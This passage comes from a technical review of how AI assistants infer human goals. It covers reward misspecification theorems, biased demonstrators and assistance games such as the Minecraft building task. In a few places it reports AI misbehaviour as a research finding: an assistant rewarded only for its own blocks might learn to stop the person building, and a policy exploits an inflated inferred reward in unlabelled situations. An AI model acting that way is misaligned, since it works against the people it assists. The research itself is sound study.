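For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then moved the observer's model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this policy, and the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got closer to it.

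These results are encouraging but narrow. Each experiment had only one unknown number, and the human test improved the model by blending in more of the right answer, which real research cannot do. The guarantee can also be very loose. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the gap between the assumed and true discounts on future rewards. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound is 500. In their grids, the squared error could not exceed 9 because the goal was worth between 1 and 4.

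### Whether a prompted simulator meets the condition

Even sensible policies can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Many natural biases behaved well in their experiments, but they left open how widely log-concavity holds.

They did not consider language models, so what their theorem implies for a simulator prompted with a goal has to be inferred. There seems to be no reason to expect such a simulator to satisfy the condition. A goal stated in words has no numerical parameter. A developer could create a scale by writing prompts that run from "slightly prefers tea" to "strongly prefers tea", but training a model to predict text does nothing to make its probabilities curve smoothly along that scale.

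A simulator might violate the log-concavity condition because it is accurate. Suppose a dinner guest who has no problem with dairy asks nothing about the dessert, while a guest who would rather avoid dairy asks what is in it. A guest with a severe allergy has brought their own dessert and also asks nothing. Silence is likely at both ends of the scale of aversion to dairy and unlikely in the middle, which log-concavity forbids. Theorem 3 therefore does not cover a simulator that has learned this pattern, even though it is a better human model than one that has not.

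An observer choosing from a list of goals will settle on the right one, given enough data, if the simulator predicts the person's behaviour better on average when prompted with their true goal than when prompted with any other goal on the list. The predictions can still be poor in absolute terms. The polite-guest simulator with its two numbers swapped fails this test, even though it perfectly predicts how many guests overall take the tea. To run the test, the developer needs people whose goals are already known.

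### When small errors grow

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their conclusion is much more pessimistic than that of Hong and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure an error in the reward. Changing the difference in value between two options from +0.01 to −0.01 reverses which one is better, while changing it from 1 to 100 does not. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance based on how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if they put all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance limits the harm that optimizing one reward instead of the other can do.

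#### What the noisy optimizer tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which errors each standard human model can tolerate when the observer sees a person's whole policy. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the only error the noisy optimizer can tolerate is a wrong value of β. This fits the first example above, where a wrong β changed the observer's confidence but not which option looked better. The person's β must also be the same in every situation, so the result does not cover someone who is careful with money but careless about lunch.

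The noisy optimizer does better if the inferred reward only has to yield the right optimal policies. The person can then deviate from the model's formula in any way, provided that they take every action at least occasionally and always take the best actions most often. This condition is broad, but it excludes someone who habitually takes the longer route to work, or who usually accepts the default although they would prefer the alternative. A model that assumes people are perfectly optimal tolerates no error.

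The 2024 paper extends the analysis to approximately correct rewards. The noisy-optimizer model is guaranteed to infer a reward within a given distance of the true one only if the person acts exactly like a noisy optimizer whose reward is within that distance of theirs. So a bias is harmless if it looks like a small change in what the person wants. For example, suppose a bias adds 1 to how much an option appears to be worth. If the option is worth 3 more than the alternative, it appears to be worth 4 more, and the recommendation stays the same. If it is worth 0.5 less, it appears to be worth 0.5 more, and the recommendation is reversed.

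#### Nearly equal behaviour, opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a human model's behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small difference in behaviour can correspond to a completely opposite reward. This result applies to the noisy optimizer. With β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, while a person who values coffee 0.01 more picks tea 49.75% of the time. Any error in the model bigger than half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

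They concede that this example is not too concerning by itself, because few people have rewards that close to zero. But excluding small rewards does not remove the problem. Shaping terms, which do not change behaviour, can make a reward function large even when the part that affects behaviour is tiny.

Near-indifference also matters because what looks like it can be a strong preference. Someone who cares a great deal about the outcome but chooses very erratically (a low β) also splits their choices almost evenly, so the observer cannot tell them apart from someone who barely cares. Getting the preference backwards hardly affects the indifferent person, but it leaves the erratic one much worse off.

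#### A slightly wrong discount

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that, for every standard human model, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount on future rewards can make the inferred reward more than slightly wrong. A year earlier, they had expected a slightly wrong discount to give only a slightly wrong reward.

The reason is shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. Suppose a person can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way, and we change their reward function, whatever it is, by adding 95 for entering the shop and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later. If their discount factor is 0.95, the later 100 counts as 95, so the changes cancel and their behaviour stays the same. If it is 0.90, the 100 counts as 90, which leaves a bonus of 5 for stopping at the shop.

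An observer who watches a person with a discount of 0.95 cannot tell the original reward from the altered one. If the observer believes the discount is 0.90, it will recommend different actions under the two rewards. A smaller gap between the discounts doesn't help, because larger bonuses can make up for it. A slightly wrong belief about how the environment responds to actions causes the same kind of problem.

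#### How the two sets of results fit together

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Both criticisms seem fair, and Hong and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. But the negative results are also weak in one respect, because they concern guarantees over a whole set of possible reward functions. A single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate such a guarantee, even if inference would work well for almost every reward that people have.

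The theorems do not contradict each other. Short-sightedness did little damage in the grid experiments because the only unknown was the value of the goal. The candidates did not include a reward that gives 95 for entering a square and −100 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates can make the inference work despite errors in the human model. For example, if only one step in the whole environment gives any reward, an error in the discount no longer matters.

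This suggests, again from reasoning rather than experiment, that stating goals in words has an advantage. Nobody would list "a reward of 95 for entering the shop and a penalty of 100 for leaving" as something a user might want. A list of goals that people would recognize therefore excludes most of the awkward pairs, as long as it includes the person's real goal.

### Taking the reward somewhere new

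The usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour is to use it in situations where nobody has seen the person act. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard human models can guarantee that the inferred reward will be reliable in such situations, even when the model describes the person perfectly.

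One of their examples is a robot on a slippery floor. When the person steers it to the right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work in the same way. Now compare two reward functions:

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Either diagonal to the right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
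| Either diagonal to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, steering right on the slippery floor earns 1 on average, steering left earns −1, and steering up or down earns 0. A person therefore behaves the same way with either reward, so watching them cannot reveal which one they have. On a dry floor the robot always moves straight, so the best action is to go right under the first reward and left under the second.

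If the new environment responds differently to even one action in one situation, the inferred reward can be the exact opposite of the true reward in that environment. This can also happen if the discount changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. A new starting point does not cause this problem. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem and give no limit on how badly an assistant might perform in a new environment, because some environments magnify small errors in the reward.

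This weakens the case for the noisy optimizer as a way to learn what people value. Even if the model is right, the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only in the original environment, and an assistant most needs to know the reward in a new one. Skalse and Abate point to earlier work showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. In the example, watching the person steer on a dry floor would be enough to resolve it.

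A goal stated in words may transfer more easily between floors, since "wants the robot on the right-hand side" means the same thing on both. That benefit comes from limiting the candidates to goals that people find natural, so a noisy optimizer with the same short list would have it too. The slippery-floor result still applies to any two goals on the list that lead to the same behaviour.

### What a human model can get wrong about a person

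The theorems measure how far a model is from a person, but not what the model gets wrong. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) points out that an observer can easily misjudge the actions available to a person, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

#### Available actions

An observer who wrongly believes a person had an option will think the person rejected it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

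Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grids with lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the robot assumed were available. When both sets contained the best route, the robot's mistakes about the options did little harm on average. Assuming too few options lowered its reward by 0.04, and assuming too many raised it by 0.04. These changes are equal and opposite because the person picks the best route either way, so swapping the two sets only reverses the sign.

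The results were far worse when the person could not choose the best route and the robot had also left out some of the routes they could choose. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst one in the robot's set, so someone who picks the less bad of two terrible routes appears to want as much lava as possible. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person could choose.

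Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options as a precaution. That would not help in the peanut example, where the robot already assumes too large a set. A simulator trained on real shoppers might do better, because it could learn that people often grab the flashy bag regardless of what they value. The robot would then infer little about the shopper's values from the purchase, as with the polite guest's tea.

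#### Information

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting passwords. A role-playing simulator can lead to the same error if its prompt mentions that the café is closed, since it will then predict the behaviour of people who know.

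#### Long-term plans

In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The simulated observer models her as a noisy optimizer and infers both the amount of noise and the value of the task. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that the task matters less to Alice than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the model attributes all nine days to noise. An observer that allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs never becomes confident that she does not care about the task.

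A human model can predict behaviour more accurately than another and still lead to the wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would drop its accuracy below 99%. A developer who chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong reward, and would notice the error only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

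Steinhardt and Evans point out that something similar happened in language modelling, where models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models built around it. They also warn that most data consists of short snapshots of many people, which seldom show how a plan turns out. The collections of separate chatbot conversations that developers use to train simulators have the same limitation.

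Some errors remain even with unlimited data about what a person would do in other circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly across a wide range of situations, but most people would not want Bob's assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but add that it is still difficult to turn these into a practical and safe algorithm.

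## Experiments with artificial demonstrators whose reward is known

A real person's reward function is unknown, so researchers can't use it to check an inferred one. Instead, they often write a program to act as the person, and choose its reward function and bias. They show the program's behaviour to an observer and compare the reward function the observer infers with the true one. Hong and colleagues used this method in their grid experiments to test what happens when the human model is slightly wrong. The experiments below mostly test whether an observer can learn a better human model from data, and how much that helps.

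### A neural network as the planner

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to replace assumptions about bias with a neural network that learns how a demonstrator plans. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a policy. Its layers approximate value iteration, a standard planning calculation that repeatedly updates each square's value using those of its neighbours. Training adjusts the details of this calculation, so the network can learn to reproduce the demonstrator's planning mistakes.

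The maps were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and moves sometimes went sideways. Two demonstrators gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The naive one set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to harmful squares, while an underconfident one made long detours. A myopic demonstrator saw only nearby rewards, and the sixth demonstrator was optimal. Each also had a noisy version, which applied the noisy optimizer's formula to that demonstrator's biased estimates.

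The first of two methods Shah and colleagues tried used tasks with known rewards. They trained the network on 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them, then froze it. For each of 1,000 new policies, they adjusted a guess at the reward until the network's output matched the policy.

The second method had no known rewards and instead assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents and used it to make initial guesses at the rewards. They then adjusted the network and these guesses together to fit 8,000 policies.

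To score a method, they planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested networks trained to copy only optimal agents or only noisy optimizers, and an exact planning calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour. Averaging their results separately for demonstrators with and without noise gives:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
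|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a noisy optimizer | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned jointly with the rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner did better than both fixed assumptions, but approximating the planner with a network reduced the reward recovered. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86% and 89%. A network trained to copy optimal agents recovered only 87.3%, even though the assumption of optimality was correct, so the approximation alone lost about 11 percentage points. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

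That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. The exact calculation did better than the learned planners on all six, although it ignored the demonstrators' biases. But it recovered less than 10% of the reward from two of the noisy demonstrators, so it would be a poor choice for someone who did not know whether to expect noise.

Much of the benefit of learning also seems to have come from detecting noise rather than bias. When the demonstrators had no noise, the learned planners did no better on average than a network that assumed the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can earn most of the reward by working out which square is best, going there and staying, which makes the test easy to do well on. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the two noisy demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards. For these, the planner learned from known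 rewards recovered about 99% of the reward, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed a noisy optimizer.

An important result for anyone who wants to use a simulator is in the paper's appendix, where Shah and colleagues also ran the joint method without first training the network on optimal agents. This version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do on grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards and 26% for the exact calculation. Yet it recovered only 2.6% of the reward, while the exact calculation recovered 98.1%. Nothing in its training tied the network's "rewards" to what the demonstrator wanted, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

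### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the problem without a neural network. In their smaller environments, they calculated the observer's beliefs exactly with Bayes' rule, so any error came from the human model. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of value iteration at a time. For example, an optimistic demonstrator overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a demonstrator with an illusion of control underestimates the role of chance.

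When the observer treated these demonstrators as noisy optimizers, the results could be worse than making no inference. Suppose a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the distant reward is not much larger. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward. It heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which an observer who kept their initial beliefs would have avoided.

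This comparison somewhat understates how well the noisy-optimizer model can perform, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting β to the demonstrator would have reduced the error in the inferred reward.

In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed a noisy optimizer. The same was true of an observer that confused two forms of myopia, one in which the person discounts future rewards too steeply and one in which they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

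When the observer knew the bias exactly, biased behaviour could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In the random environments, seven of the eight kinds of imperfect planner did so at some strength. Chan and colleagues explain this using mutual information:

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

Here H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(θ | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's policy. The difference is large when different rewards lead to different policies, and zero when the person would behave the same way under every candidate reward, however sensible that behaviour is.

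Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first option, so an observer can't tell from their choices which of the three values is right. A noisy optimizer with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value. An observer who sees enough choices can therefore work out the value, but only if they know β, because someone with β = 2 and a value of 1 takes the option 88% of the time, just like someone with β = 1 and a value of 2.

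Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver had to merge into a lane with two other cars, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when the weight was high enough, and merged between the cars otherwise. This difference gave the observer 0.70 units, about as much as ruling out half of the candidates.

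The rational driver's weight on speed had no practical effect in this situation, but it could on another road. A human model that includes people's biases can therefore provide useful information that a model of rational behaviour cannot.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

People sometimes do not know what they want until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with four slot machines that pay out with unknown probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person suggests a machine and a robot decides which one to play. The person sees whether the chosen machine pays out, but the robot sees only the person's suggestions.

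Chan and colleagues trained a robot to help each of five kinds of learner. They also trained one to help an expert who already knows the best machine and occasionally slips, and then paired it with the learners. The table gives the change in total payout compared with the person playing alone:

| How the person chooses | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for the expert |
|---|---|---|
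| Usually picks the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Balances trying machines and using the best one almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that treated them as noisy experts than with no help. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse than with no help even when the robot modelled it correctly, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot.

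The expert model fails because a learner's mistakes depend on one another. Someone who has bad luck with a good machine may avoid it from then on and never learn that it is good. If the robot assumes that the person's most frequent choice is the best one, both can keep choosing a worse machine unless the robot makes the person try the others.

Modelling the person as the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. The robot trained with the near-optimal learner made four of the five learners worse off, including the near-optimal learner itself. The robot trained with the learner that usually picks the machine with the best record helped all four weaker learners. So training with a more competent simulated person does not necessarily produce a better assistant.

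Here too, teams did better when the person's choices revealed more about which machine was best. Across 12 strategies, the mutual information between the best machine and the person's first five choices had a correlation of −0.82 with the team's shortfall, which is how many fewer payouts it earned than it would have by always playing the best machine. For example, switching machines only after a loss is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, but it lets the robot infer the result of every round. With a suitable robot, a person using this strategy had a shortfall of 3.5 payouts, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone.

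*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows theoretically that an observer can eventually learn how much more one option is worth than another by counting how often a person picks each, provided the person gradually comes to behave like a noisy optimizer with a known β. This works because how often such a person picks each option depends on the differences in worth.

### Learning the reward directly from behaviour

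The methods so far use a human model to predict behaviour from a reward, then invert that model to infer the reward from observed behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using tasks in which both are known. One part of the network condenses the recorded behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any given situation. The demonstrator can simply gesture towards the goal, as long as the training data contain similar gestures.

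Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions converge to the average reward given the behaviour. An assistant that maximizes this average achieves the highest expected reward possible with the same evidence. The labels replace an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

On Shah and colleagues' grids, the direct method recovered nearly all of the reward from all 12 demonstrators. It matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in every case, using the same total number of labelled policies. This changes the lesson of the 2019 experiments, because it shows that the labelled data contained enough information to correct for the biases and that the approximate planner had lost some of it. The result is less encouraging for a developer who has no labels.

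Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They inferred a reward from demonstrations, trained a new policy to maximize it, and measured how close the arm or object came to the goal, where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the destination. The policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored about 0, as expected, because they copy the gesture without any labels to interpret it.

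In a more unusual test, on a reaching task, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The direct method scored 0.93, against 0.96 with the true reward. The imitation methods scored −0.93 or worse, meaning the arm was on average almost twice as far from the goal as when it started. Systematic errors did little harm because each goal still led to different behaviour. Random noise was harder to overcome because it made the behaviour for different goals look alike.

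The method needed a lot of labels. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, or 12.8 million labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the method's score on the pick-and-place task with circling demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some failures occurred because the labels did not cover every situation the new policy could reach. The inferred reward was sometimes too high in unlabelled situations, and the policy learned to reach them.

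A variant that predicted only the position of the goal scored 0.76 from 80 tasks. It had the advantage of a built-in assumption that every goal was a position, and it used a ready-made policy to reach the predicted position, so there was no inferred reward to exploit. This fits the earlier point that inference is more robust when the candidates are restricted to goals people would recognize.

#### Training and deployment have to match

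The guarantee applies only if the behaviour and rewards at deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. This requires more than people behaving the same way for a given goal.

In the earlier example of the host who has made a pot of tea, 95% of guests who prefer tea accept it, as do 80% of those who prefer coffee. If half of the guests in the training data prefer tea, the direct method learns that someone who accepts it has a 54% chance of preferring it. If the host then moves to a town where guests are just as polite but only 10% prefer tea, the right answer becomes 12%, but the network still gives 54%. An observer with a human model could keep the 95% and 80% acceptance rates and change only the prior belief.

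Researchers can also train a separate human model for each goal on labelled behaviour, which keeps this flexibility. *GRAIL (2026)* does this to recognize goals. In one test, the demonstrators habitually preferred one of several equally short routes through a grid. The method learned a policy for each of two goals from ten demonstrations per goal, then identified the right goal every time after seeing 20–40% of a new route. A method that assumed optimal behaviour did worse because it gave equally short routes the same value, so it could not use the habit as evidence of the goal. GRAIL's approach is a small-scale version of a simulator with a goal input, and it works because the training data are labelled with each demonstrator's goal.

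### What artificial demonstrators cannot show

Every artificial demonstrator has a reward function that a researcher wrote, and most have a single bias that stays the same across tasks. People have many biases, including some that nobody has discovered, and may not have a single reward function. A method that fails with these simple demonstrators is unlikely to work with people, but success with the demonstrators is much weaker evidence that it will.

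Chan, Critch and Dragan explain why repeating the experiments with people and asking them what they want would not provide an independent check. Researchers would have to infer people's rewards from their choices or their reports, and biases may affect both. If the researchers were wrong about the biases, they would also be wrong about people's "true" rewards, and the experiment would not reveal the error. Giving people a goal, such as winning a game, avoids part of this problem, but then the results concern goals that people have accepted from someone else.

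Knowing the reward does not guarantee that an observer can learn the bias either. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook or focus on certain objects. The observer could estimate a driver's tendency to ignore traffic cones fairly well from the driver's behaviour, but a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to estimate. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers with this tendency usually paid attention to parked cars anyway.

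Experiments with real people, whose true reward is unknown, usually test predictions of their behavior instead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, recorded 52 people playing a road-crossing game and used existing recordings of 47 people playing a driving game. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan to the end. Letting the planning distance vary with the situation raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 55% to 65% in the road-crossing game and from 63% to 72% in the driving game.

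That is a substantial improvement in prediction, but the inferred reward remained consistent with the one from the standard method. Nobody knows how close either reward is to what the players wanted. Predictive accuracy alone is not enough to judge this, because Shah and colleagues' best predictor recovered only 2.6% of the reward.

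## Assistance games played with imitated humans

Another way to judge a human model is to train an assistant with it and see whether the assistant helps real people. In a game, researchers can give people a goal and measure how much of it they achieve.

### Cooking with an imitated partner

An early test of this kind used Overcooked, the soup-cooking game on which Laidlaw and Dragan later tested the noisy optimizer. Game-playing agents often learn through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This works well in two-player competitive games, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent counts on its partner to help it earn 8 points,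 but the partner makes the wrong move and they earn 1, the worst possible outcome.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens, with about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with this imitated partner, and tested it with a second imitation model built from different recordings. The agent did much better with this test partner than agents trained by playing with copies of themselves. In one kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

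The same pattern appeared, less strongly, with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller because people learned the self-play agents' odd habits and worked around them, which the imitation model could not do. They also found that relying on an inaccurate human model can hurt performance. A planner that used one imitation model to predict its partner got stuck in loops when its partner was the other imitation model.

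In Overcooked, both players know from the start that they want to deliver soup, so it is not an assistance game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent can fail when the person has a preference that the agent did not encounter in training. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, but a person who dislikes onions might cook only tomato soup. An agent that had practised only with partners who cooked onion soup spoiled this person's tomato soups.

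### A building game with a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger game, in which a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). Only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to discover the goal. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, while earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, but adding the final decorations requires a lot.

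Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, using an imitation model as the builder. The builder alone completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. The best PPO assistant contributed only 7% of the house and cut the builder's work to 191 blocks. Early in training, an assistant that does not know the goal mostly loses points by building, so it learns to do almost nothing. The pair also share a score, which makes it hard to separate the assistant's contribution from the builder's. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant an incentive to stop the person from building.

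Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability with which the assistant should take each action
- the total reward to expect from here on
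- the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The last two outputs supply what AlphaZero gets from the rules of chess. To search, the program picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a reply from the predicted human actions, and works out the resulting position. It cannot look up the reward because it does not know the house, so it averages over its predictions:

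$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\;\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

Here *a<sup>H</sup>* and *a<sup>R</sup>* are the human's and the assistant's actions, θ is a possible house, *h* is the history so far and *h′* is the history after both actions. Suppose the network gives a 60% chance that an empty location should hold stone and a 40% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the chance of stone were 45%, placing it would lose 0.1 points on average, and the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence.

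The program continues down the tree until it reaches a position it has not tried, uses the network to estimate that position's value, and passes the estimate back up. After 100 such simulations, it favours the actions it explored most. Training then moves the network's action probabilities towards the results of the search, and its other outputs towards the actual rewards, house and human actions.

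With the same imitated builder, AssistanceZero's assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's work from 200 blocks to 158. The trained network did just as well without searching, so the benefit of the search came during training. A version with no memory of earlier moves did not help the builder.

Like the direct method of Schwarzer and colleagues, the assistant learns to predict the goal from examples of behaviour labelled with the true goal, without explicitly computing a likelihood. But here a human model generates all the behaviour, so the assistant learns what a wall or a missing block indicates about that model's goals. If the same actions indicate different goals in real people, the assistant will infer the wrong goals.

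### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models, all of which see the blueprint. Two learned to build by maximizing the reward. One was trained with PPO plus a bonus for randomness, which approximates a noisy optimizer, and the other with AlphaZero. Three more imitated five people who were recorded building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the people worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the blueprint. One imitation model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three models were hybrids, each of which added planning to one of the imitation models.

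This table compares the two reward-maximizing models with the best imitation model and the best hybrid, both of which used all 18 sessions:

| Builder | Cross entropy with people's actions | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO noisy optimizer | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
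| Hybrid | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Cross entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a person's next action, so lower is better. A score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 6.85 to about 0.1%. Spreading probability evenly over the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 10. The noisy optimizer did worse than that because it gave high probability to quick, efficient building, and people did not build that way.

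A noisy optimizer could probably do better than this. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the hybrid to match people's actions and pace, but report only one noise setting for the PPO model. Fitting the noise to people's behavior might have helped, but it would not have given the model their habits.

The imitation model, by contrast, predicts the next action best, but when it builds a whole house, it finishes only 71% of it in the time people take to finish 95%. Its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong.

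### Combining imitation with planning

The hybrid uses a method called piKL, which comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. In its simplest form, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$$

where Q(a) is the value of action *a*, τ is the imitation model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes departures from it. The solution makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the formula that combined imitation with planning in the earlier tea example, with β equal to 1/λ. A large λ keeps the simulated person close to the recorded habits, and a small one makes them pursue the goal more single-mindedly. In Minecraft, the hybrid plans with a tree search that approximately solves a close variant of this problem.

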